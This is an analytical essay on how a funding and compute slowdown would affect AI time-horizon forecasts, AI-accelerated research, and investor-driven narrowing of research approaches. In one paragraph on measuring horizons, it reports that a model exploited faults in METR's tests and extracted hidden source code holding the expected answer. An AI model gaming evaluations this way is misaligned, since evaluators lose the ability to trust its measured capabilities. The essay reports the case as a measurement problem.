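The table assumes that the slowdown starts at once. If compute growth halves a year from now instead, the horizon will already have reached 128 hours, and month-long tasks will arrive about six weeks late rather than 14 months late. Laboratories order capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so much of next year's compute would still arrive even if investors lost confidence today.

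A slowdown delays distant milestones more, because more of the doublings they need come after it begins. A work year, about 2,000 hours, is seven doublings from 16 hours. If growth halved after a year, that milestone would come 16 months late. Requiring higher reliability also lengthens the delay, because a model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon and needs more doublings to reach the same milestone.

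### The forecast from OpenAI's 2025 plans

For their own forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that chips would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate and that spending after 2030 would keep growing at the rate of the projection's last year. Under these assumptions, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

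On this path, models reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute had stayed on trend. The delay is about two years for one-week tasks at 50% success and seven years for one-month tasks at 80% success.

Some of these delays no longer follow from the model. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Even if the horizon kept doubling at the old rate of once every 196 days, models would reach 50% success on month-long tasks in early 2028. If it doubled every four months, they would reach that level around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since 2025, which moves the projected slowdown later. A slowdown in 2028 could still delay the date when models can complete year-long tasks, or complete month-long tasks nearly every time.

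### A test on two model families

The historical trend can't show that compute drives the horizon, because two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will look proportional whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore tested whether ε is constant in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer varied the compute but used nearly the same methods, so if ε is constant, a plot of horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

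Most of the 30 data points were horizons inferred from scores on other benchmarks. The Llama models were measured directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than in METR's usual measurements. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

The line levelled off somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, which left the largest with too little for its size. To correct for this, the researchers used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate how much compute a model with well-balanced size and training text would have needed to reach the same loss. This correction raised R² to 0.949.

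A slightly curved line fits even better, with an R² of 0.972. On that curve, each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less, and the delay for one-week tasks at 50% grows from two years to seven. So if returns to compute are diminishing, the main forecast understates how much a slowdown would delay progress. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive either way. Both model families date from 2024, before heavy RL became normal, so they may not be a reliable guide to the models of 2026.

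The test checks how the horizon depends on compute when methods stay fixed. A larger gap is that it doesn't check the claim that methods improve in proportion to experimental compute. That claim accounts for nearly half of the predicted slowdown. The next table shows how much the claim matters if compute growth halves from fivefold to 2.2-fold a year.

| What drives better methods | Fall in the horizon's growth rate | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
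|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute only | 50% | 27 months |
| Experimental compute and human researchers | about 45% | 25 months |
| Neither (methods improve threefold a year regardless) | 30% | 19 months |

The middle row comes from an appendix to the paper, where OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year while compute growth slows. A company short of money would probably hire less too, which would bring the result back towards 50%.

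### The faster trend since 2024

Growth in the horizon since 2024 is hard to reconcile with strict proportionality between the horizon and research compute. OpenAI's research compute and the horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, so the recent 17-fold annual growth in the horizon should require about 17-fold annual growth in compute. But OpenAI's compute has grown only about fourfold a year, with spending roughly tripling and chips getting cheaper. That is close to the horizon's long-run growth rate.

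Part of the mismatch may come from using the time people take on a task to measure its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of that time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

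Models crossed this easy stretch in 2024. On METR's newer tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months later, a doubling time of 80 days. Above the easy stretch, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the doubling time was about 113 days. These comparisons are between single models and have wide error bars, but they suggest that the easy stretch explains only part of the acceleration.

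Reinforcement learning probably explains more. Its early growth added so little to total training compute that it would barely affect a model that tracks the total. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Longer reasoning could also have lengthened horizons without affecting the model's compute totals, because Whitfill and colleagues excluded inference compute.

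If cheap RL caused the acceleration, the horizon's growth should slow back down once RL takes up a large share of the training budget, even if funding keeps growing. In that case, a forecaster who applied a funding slowdown to a four-month doubling time would start from a pace that was about to end anyway.

### Horizons at the edge of the test

It's also hard to tell whether the trend has already changed. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Its January suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates.

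Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit faults in the tests. METR detected more of these attempts than it had for any other public model tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

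In a note for METR (2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors complains that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the data fit several growth curves. It also argues that METR overstates horizons at 80% success about tenfold, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones pull the true horizon down. The essay estimates that this shifts forecast dates by no more than about a year. That holds if horizons double every four months, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months. But if compute growth halved, the same error would shift the dates by more than two years.

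In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at programming. For example, METR's staff did not find any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

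### If AI systems do the research

Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes a research loop driven by AI labour. In the model, methods depend only on experimental compute, so adding a million AI researchers would make no difference. If AI systems can take over enough of the research, a funding slowdown would matter less than the model predicts.

Their appendix gives a way to estimate how much AI labour would be needed to offset slower compute growth. It combines labour and compute in one formula, with labour given about two-thirds of the weight. If compute growth halved from fivefold a year, effective research labour would have to grow about eightfold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon on trend. No laboratory could hire people that fast, but AI systems might add labour at that rate for a time.

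The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an 11-week investigation inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

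That would be strong evidence against proportionality if it held up, but outsiders can't check most of it because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other laboratories. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when one counts Anthropic's unreleased models.

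Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, since otherwise they have to wait to test their extra ideas. If AI triples effective labour, progress speeds up 1.8-fold with the same compute, or threefold if the company also triples its research compute. After accounting for this increase in compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself contributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

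Both estimates could be partly right, because METR ruled out training compute while Tadepalli's argument concerns compute for experiments. The difference matters a great deal for a funding slowdown because, in Tadepalli's account, much of the speed-up from AI would disappear if Anthropic could no longer afford to expand its experiments. This has not yet been tested, because Anthropic's research budget has grown so fast.

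AI labour also costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update on its own research, reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that rate, the median researcher would use $600,000 worth over 250 working days. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, but the agents still occupy chips that could serve customers or run experiments. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

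So a laboratory can't treat AI research agents as a free substitute for compute. A funding slowdown would limit both the agents and the experiments it could run, unless the price of running the agents fell fast enough to make up for it. I think this makes proportionality a better guide to a severe slowdown than METR's 80% figure implies, though probably still too pessimistic.

### From benchmark tasks to real work

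Dates based on METR's horizon are also a poor guide to when AI can do real tasks of the same length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

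The 33-fold gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is about five doublings. If real-work horizons doubled every four months, they would trail the benchmark by 20 months. If compute growth halved, they would trail it by 40 months. Naam also thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict.

OpenAI's own figures suggest faster progress at lower reliability. From March to October, the success rate of its agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Because the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Reliable work seems to be improving more slowly, and by Whitfill and colleagues'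 reasoning, a funding slowdown would also delay it most.

### What other forecasters assume about compute

Ord has said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", even without a funding slowdown. He thinks new compute and the remaining room to scale RL would keep progress from slowing much in 2026, but that the same growth in spending would produce less progress afterwards. METR's horizons might not show this change at first, because they don't account for cost.

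The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on the research loop that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI systems speed up their own development. By late 2026 they complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year, according to Naam. The group has since revised its forecasts more than once. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, it moved them earlier after METR's report on Anthropic. thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

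Funding in 2028 hardly matters to a forecast that places a milestone in 2027, because laboratories have already contracted for the compute they will use that year. Only something that stopped them from using it, such as a deliberate safety pause, could delay the milestone.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects a much later date. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast doesn't specify how compute will grow, but spending can't keep growing at today's pace beyond the mid-2030s, so a 2050 date implies many years of slower compute growth. A funding slowdown in 2028 would start that period earlier and might move the forecast by less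 than its margin of error.

Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, and they don't choose a date. For example, they say shortages of data and energy might slow progress, and AI that accelerates AI research might speed it up.

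## How investors' expectations shape which approaches get tried

If funding slowed, developers might look for a cheaper kind of model, provided someone would pay for the search. Forecasts of a slowdown generally assume that they would keep building the same kind with less money. According to Premise 4, investors' expectations decide which routes developers try. Investors could have this influence because scaling is easy to forecast, chips suit existing models, competition rewards quick results, or a few companies attract most of the capital.

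### Why a forecastable gain attracts money

A scaling law lets a laboratory estimate the loss of a larger model before it pays for the training run. Nobody can make that estimate for a method that has only run on small models. Suppose a laboratory can spend $1 billion on either of two plans. Scaling up its current model should bring in $1.4 billion. A new method has a 5% chance of bringing in $40 billion and a 95% chance of earning nothing, so it brings in more on average ($2 billion) but will probably lose the whole investment.

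A venture fund can accept a 5% chance of success on each bet if it makes many bets. With thirty independent bets, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. Thirty early experiments at $10 million each cost $300 million, which a large fund can afford, but thirty full-scale training runs at $1 billion each would cost $30 billion, which it can't. Predictability should therefore matter little for first experiments and much more when a promising small result has to be confirmed with a large model.

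This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence of how many projects stall at that point. It also depends on investors treating scaling laws as forecasts of profit, but the laws predict a model's loss, which is only loosely related to reasoning and even more loosely to revenue.

Altman, who has praised the predictability of scaling, doesn't seem to expect the present design to last. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* as betting that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. The transformer's improvement over LSTMs was equivalent to using about 350 times the compute at 2023 scale, according to curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues. Marcus takes Altman's remark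 as a sign that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling, but Altman can expect a better architecture and still expect the present one to repay its investors.

### Chips that suit one kind of model

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers invented backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust each parameter, in 1963 and reinvented it twice. By 1989 they had combined it with the kind of network that later transformed image recognition. Yet it took about three decades for most of the field to accept deep neural networks as a promising direction.

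Hooker blames the processors of the time, which handled instructions largely one after another and spent much of their time waiting for data from memory. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which is much faster on a chip that can do many multiplications at once. GPUs could do this because companies had designed them for video game graphics. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

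Symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge and rules by hand, was luckier with its tools because it suited LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that AI students learned until the mid-1990s. Hooker suspects that its long popularity depended partly on that fit.

Neural networks may now have the same kind of advantage over whatever could replace them. When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop. It made economic sense only if it would be used for more than three years, so designers concentrated on operations in models that companies already sold. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion,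 in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token at a time.

Poor hardware support can make a good idea look bad. If a new design can use only a tenth of a chip's capacity and a transformer can use all of it, the new design has to learn as much from a tenth of the arithmetic to cost the same. A researcher who compares their costs may blame the new design's higher cost on the method itself rather than on its poor fit with the chip.

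Researchers can also influence chip designers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before they are widely available, which also gives manufacturers a market to build for. Hooker herself expected chips to adapt to some methods they handled poorly, such as networks with most of their connections removed. She admits that her general claim is hard to test, because nobody can find out how an idea would have done on different hardware.

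The hardware argument is most convincing for radical designs, such as analog circuits or systems that imitate the brain's spiking neurons. It applies less to most of the alternatives that have attracted large investments. World models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings change) and programs trained purely by reinforcement learning are usually neural networks too, and they rely on the same multiplications.

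### Rivals and deadlines

OpenAI pulled back from Sora, its video generator, because it lacked the compute to sustain both Sora and its main models. Sora was expensive and depended on different technology from those models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in an interview reported by R&D World that separate branches are "very hard to sustain in a world where there is limited compute". His account is first-hand, and OpenAI is one of the best-funded laboratories in the world. But Sora is a product, and pulling back from it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped a cheaper route to reasoning.

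Llion Jones, who co-invented the transformer and co-founded the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI, said at a TED AI conference in October 2025 that research had narrowed despite record amounts of money and talent. He blamed investors who press for returns and researchers who rush to publish before their rivals. He recalled that the transformer had grown out of informal conversations, without pressure from managers. His account carries weight because he took part in that work, but he also runs a company that promotes other approaches.

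*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) reviews several economic models of why competition might narrow research. In Daron Acemoglu's model, researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and continuing to work on an alternative, and they have strong incentives to improve the dominant one even when diversity would be better for society. In Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus's model, firms race for discoveries that pay off soon and neglect others that would be worth more in the long run.

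This can happen even when everyone acts sensibly. Suppose an improvement to today's models is sure to be worth $100 million, of which the developer keeps $60 million before rivals copy it. A new learning method has a 20% chance of being worth $1 billion, but rivals would copy it so quickly that its inventor would keep only $100 million. Society would gain more on average from trying the new method ($200 million rather than $100 million). But the developer would expect to earn $20 million from the new method and $60 million from the improvement, so it chooses the improvement.

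Most young companies also have to show revenue sooner than they used to. Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm DataTribe that a strong startup now needs about $3 million in annual recurring revenue before its first large funding round (Series A). A few years ago the rule of thumb was $1 million. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* (2026) advises founders that investors in 2027 will want evidence of customer demand as well as a compelling idea. A company that needs five years to develop a new way of learning can't easily meet either condition.

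However, competition hasn't prevented large changes in method. Google researchers invented the transformer, and OpenAI released the first successful reasoning model while competing with several other laboratories. Developers then rapidly expanded their use of RL. Companies evidently adopt a new method quickly once it works on their existing models and chips. The economic models give more reason to worry about methods that would first need years of unprofitable work.

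### Two-fifths of the world's venture capital

Startups around the world raised $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Crunchbase data in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). That was more than the $440 billion they raised in all of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion, or 43% of the first-half total.

A few very large deals account for that share. TMTPost's *2026，AI 重写风投* (2026) lists first-quarter rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. The $65 billion that Anthropic raised in the second quarter made up most of the rest. The two companies' share was much smaller a year earlier, and it fell sharply after these deals.

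| Period | World venture funding | OpenAI and Anthropic | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $97 billion | $13 billion | 13% |
| First half of 2026 | $510 billion | $217 billion | 43% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $187 billion | $10 billion | 5% |

The first row comes from BusinessLIVE's *AI boom drives global venture funding to new heights* (2025) and counts only Anthropic's round. The last row uses figures from the research firm CB Insights, reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). Crunchbase puts the total for the same quarter lower, at $159 billion, which would raise the share to 6%.

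The share may rise again, since OpenAI was still raising money in October. But Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and OpenAI plans to, so venture statistics will include less and less of the money these companies raise.

Other startups raised more money despite the giant rounds at OpenAI and Anthropic. Without those two, startups raised $293 billion in the first half of 2026, a third more than all startups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, raised in an average half of 2025. But the money went to fewer companies. CB Insights counted 8,200 AI deals in the first nine months of 2026, 21% fewer than a year earlier, although the amount invested in AI had almost tripled.

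Deal counts are a poor measure of how many approaches get tried, because most AI startups sell applications of existing models. A company that builds a legal assistant on Claude, for example, isn't looking for another way of learning. Reports on early-stage funding also conflict. UDN's *全球創投單季投資1,709億美元 AI資金從模型流向算力、能源* (2026) cites the accounting firm KPMG's finding that the funding gap for early-stage startups is widening worldwide. In the United States, Help Net Security reports that the volume of seed deals, the earliest rounds, reached its highest level in about three years.

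TMTPost makes a stronger case that fewer people now decide what gets funded. In the first quarter of 2026, five firms raised about 73% of the new money in US venture funds. If each investor has an independent 10% chance of backing an unusual idea, an inventor who can approach fifty investors will almost certainly find a backer, while one who can approach only five has a 41% chance.

It is less clear whether this concentration will last. The same article argues that it reinforces itself, because the companies with the most compute can serve customers more cheaply and gather more data from them. Critics point to the internet boom of the 1990s, when money first went to a few portals and infrastructure companies and later spread out. TMTPost replies that barriers to entry were falling then and are rising now. It says the concentration is probably cyclical if AI's share of venture funding drops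 below 50% within four to six quarters. According to CB Insights, that share fell from about 77% in the first half of 2026 to 55% in the third quarter.

### Measuring the diversity of research

Papers offer a more direct way to count approaches than funding rounds do. Klinger and colleagues collected 1.84 million papers posted online by August 2020, picked out those on AI and used an algorithm to sort their contents into about 560 topics. They then calculated three measures of diversity, based on how evenly the papers are spread over the topics, how different the topics are from each other, and both combined.

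The diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, and levelled off from 2017 by the first and third measures. The second measure followed a different path, with earlier growth. The early deep learning boom therefore broadened AI research, and the claim that the field later narrowed rests mainly on a plateau and on hints of a decline in some versions of the analysis.

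Klinger and colleagues also compared papers with and without company authors. In equal-sized samples from after 2015, the company papers were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning, advertising, recommendation systems and computing infrastructure. Universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and older AI methods.

The difference is less certain after accounting for how much each organisation publishes. Companies had lower diversity in eight of nine basic regressions on data from 188 organisations, but only two of those eight results were clearly distinguishable from chance. Another nine regressions added a separate constant for each organisation. That constant already captures whether the organisation is a company, so these regressions can't properly isolate the effect of being one.

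Some leading universities, including MIT and Stanford, appeared about as narrow as Google and Microsoft, though the margins of error were wide. Sixty per cent of company papers had a university co-author, and the universities that worked with companies most were also among the most cited. Papers with company authors received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic and year. Companies may steer academics towards their own interests, or they may choose to work with academics who already share them. Klinger and colleagues say their study is descriptive and can't separate these explanations.

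The data also end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, so they can't show the effects of present spending. They don't include work that companies keep secret, either. And a topic's share of papers can fall while more people work on it. If a field publishes four times as many papers and an older method's share falls from 20% to 10%, the number of papers on that method still doubles.

Opinion since then has mostly been critical. In a 2023 interview with Mols, David Danks, a professor of data science and philosophy, called for many more kinds of AI and warned that the focus on deep learning might limit progress.

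### What researchers expect from scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed AI researchers for a report by a 24-member panel. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

It is unclear how many people that percentage is based on. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to a panel of hundreds of AI researchers, but respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. About 55% chose reasoning, 36% public perceptions of AI, and 31% robots and other AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of 150 to 260 people. That is enough people to rule out a fluke, but those with strong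 views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* mentions only language models, but the survey question covered all current AI approaches. Someone who expects reinforcement learning or world models to work after a conceptual breakthrough could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks the whole field is on the wrong track, so the result gives investors little guidance on what to fund instead.

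Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, where few people can afford to train large models, and 19% worked in corporate research. Academics have a professional interest in cheaper methods, just as the heads of AI companies have an interest in methods that need enormous budgets.

The answers also date from before March 2025. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Since then, language models have solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4. They may have used ordinary programs as tools, but the estimate now looks too high for mathematics. The answers on AGI concern a broader goal, and later test scores don't show whether they were right.

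### Laboratories that bet on something else

Investors have given billions of dollars to researchers who think language models are not enough. Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, raised $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kommersant. That tied it for the second-largest AI round of the quarter, after OpenAI's. The other amounts in the table come from press reports in the first half of 2026 and are approximate. The last column shows how many training runs the money would buy at $500 million each, Bengio and colleagues' estimate for a leading run.

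| Laboratory | What it is betting on | Reported funding | Equivalent in leading training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence (Ilya Sutskever) | New research ideas tested on large computers | $5 billion in one quarter | 10 |
| AMI Labs (Yann LeCun) | World models | $1 billion | 2 |
| Ineffable Intelligence (David Silver) | RL from the system's own experience | $1.1 billion | 2 |
| Flapping Airplanes | Learning from much less data | $180 million | less than 1 |

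LeCun's approach builds on JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). A JEPA model compresses its input into a short numerical summary and predicts how that summary will change, whereas a language model predicts the exact next token and a video generator predicts every pixel. Given a video of a car passing a tree, a JEPA model could learn to predict where the car goes without predicting how every leaf moves.

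LeCun wants to combine such a model with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. Before acting, the system could use its world model to simulate several actions and choose the best. So far, as Transformer explains, this works only for fairly short, specific tasks. In one demonstration, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. This is a real result in robotics, but it doesn't show that the approach can close the gaps in planning and abstract reasoning that LeCun wants it to close.

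Pure RL has a longer record of success in games, where a program can play millions of rounds against itself. Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Going beyond games is harder. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, yet people learn to drive in about 50 hours. A system that learns only from experience may therefore need even more compute than a language model unless it learns much more efficiently. Flapping Airplanes is working on making learning more efficient.

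Sutskever has disclosed much less about his methods. He divides recent history into an age of research up to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers", so he doesn't expect a small budget to be enough.

These sums are large for research but small compared with what the leading laboratories spend. They total about $7 billion, or 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent more than that on compute in the third quarter alone. An alternative laboratory can afford many medium-sized experiments and perhaps a few large ones, but it couldn't serve hundreds of millions of users.

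The founders' reputations may partly explain why investors backed them. Sutskever, LeCun and Silver were famous before they started their companies, so investors could judge the founders even if they couldn't judge the method. An unknown researcher with the same idea would probably find it harder to raise a billion dollars. Flapping Airplanes has less famous founders and raised much less, but it was raising money again in October, according to *In AI, it's a tale of two diverging investor classes* (Hof, 2026).

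Large companies also hedge by funding more than one approach. Google DeepMind announced at the start of 2025 that it would build very large models to simulate the world. A good world model might therefore come from a company that also sells language models.

### Lock-in or good judgement

Marcus thinks society has placed "literally a trillion dollar bet" on a mistaken idea. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he argued that scaling laws are only observations and had already begun to fail, citing GPT-5 as a disappointment. He would prefer systems made of specialised parts, some of them symbolic, because he thinks the human mind has parts that work in different ways.

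GPT-5 is only weak evidence that scaling fails, because it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Models have improved greatly since the lecture, but much of that improvement involved reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better tools, so it doesn't show that scaling pretraining alone is enough.

AlphaFold 3, Marcus's favourite AI system, also complicates his case. It only predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, yet Google DeepMind developed it with a sister company during the language-model boom. So at least one large company was willing to pay for a specialised system when it had a clear purpose.

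The opposite reading is that money has gone to scaling because scaling works. It draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which the RL pioneer Richard Sutton argued that, over decades of AI research, general methods that use growing compute had beaten methods built on human knowledge. On this view, investors who paid for larger computers were right about what mattered most, and those computers will be just as useful if the next good method is different.

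Sutton has become a critic of language models, and R&D World reports that he publicly praised Marcus for pointing out their limits. This could be consistent with his earlier view, though R&D World describes it as a reversal. Language models learn from human writing, so Sutton can regard them as another method that relies on human knowledge and still expect a method that learns from experience, using large amounts of compute, to do better. He and Marcus agree about what is wrong with language models but not about what should replace them, because Marcus wants to build in more structure, which *The Bitter Lesson* warns against.

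If investors merely follow results, money should move quickly to any other method that does well. The rush into RL after o1 fits this, although RL was an addition to language models and didn't threaten anyone's existing investment. If investors are locked in, some methods should match language models at equal cost in fair tests and still fail to raise money. Nobody has shown such a case for reasoning, but this is only weak evidence against lock-in, because unfunded methods never get a fair test at large scale.

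Present evidence supports a limited form of premise 4. Investors' expectations strongly affect how much compute each approach gets, and probably how soon anyone tests it at scale. They haven't stopped well-known researchers from trying other approaches, so premise 2 is beginning to get a real test. If these laboratories fail over the next few years, that would count somewhat in favour of premise 2, but only for the approaches they tried and the budgets they had.

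### If money became scarce

A laboratory that can't afford a run ten times larger has more reason to look for a method ten times more efficient. But a funding shortage could also make laboratories less willing to try new methods, because managers under pressure tend to protect the work that brings in revenue. Brockman's explanation for OpenAI's retreat from Sora, that limited compute led the company to concentrate on its main line, points to the second response.

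Earlier cuts in AI funding offer a little evidence of how a downturn affects which approaches get tried. The AAAI panel recalls that AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and that many people working on machine learning later avoided the term "artificial intelligence". In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut AI research at all but a few universities. These cuts reduced funding across the field and did not redirect money to neglected ideas.

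Hooker describes how Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, an unusual computer that could carry out many operations at once. The company went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended. This shows how vulnerable unconventional hardware is when it depends on one patient funder. But most special-purpose AI machines of that period favoured logic programs, so the cut didn't end an early equivalent of the GPU for neural networks.

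Neural networks survived decades of neglect because a few academics could study them with little money. Klinger and colleagues quote an interview with the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, in which the interviewer wrote that backpropagation, a method for training these networks, had for decades been "cool math that didn't really accomplish anything". A funding cut today might do more harm to ideas whose advantage appears only at large scale, such as the better balance between model size and training text, because universities could more easily keep studying an idea through a downturn if small experiments showed its advantage.

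The effect would also depend on who ran short of money. Hof reports that in October 2026 public investors were marking down AI companies over data-centre spending while venture capitalists kept funding startups. If only the largest companies had to cut back, they would need less new capacity, and chips they had already ordered might become cheap to rent. Some of their researchers would leave, as LeCun and Sutskever did when money was more plentiful. If the rental price halved, a laboratory with $1 billion could run twice as many experiments, at least until the chips became outdated.

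If venture investors lost confidence too, startups without revenue would suffer first. Those that had recently raised enough money for several years could keep going, but new ones would struggle to start. Investors' demand for early revenue suggests that most would cut speculative work before proven products. A funding squeeze would then widen the range of approaches tried only if governments, universities or a few wealthy backers used the cheaper chips to test ideas that others had dropped.
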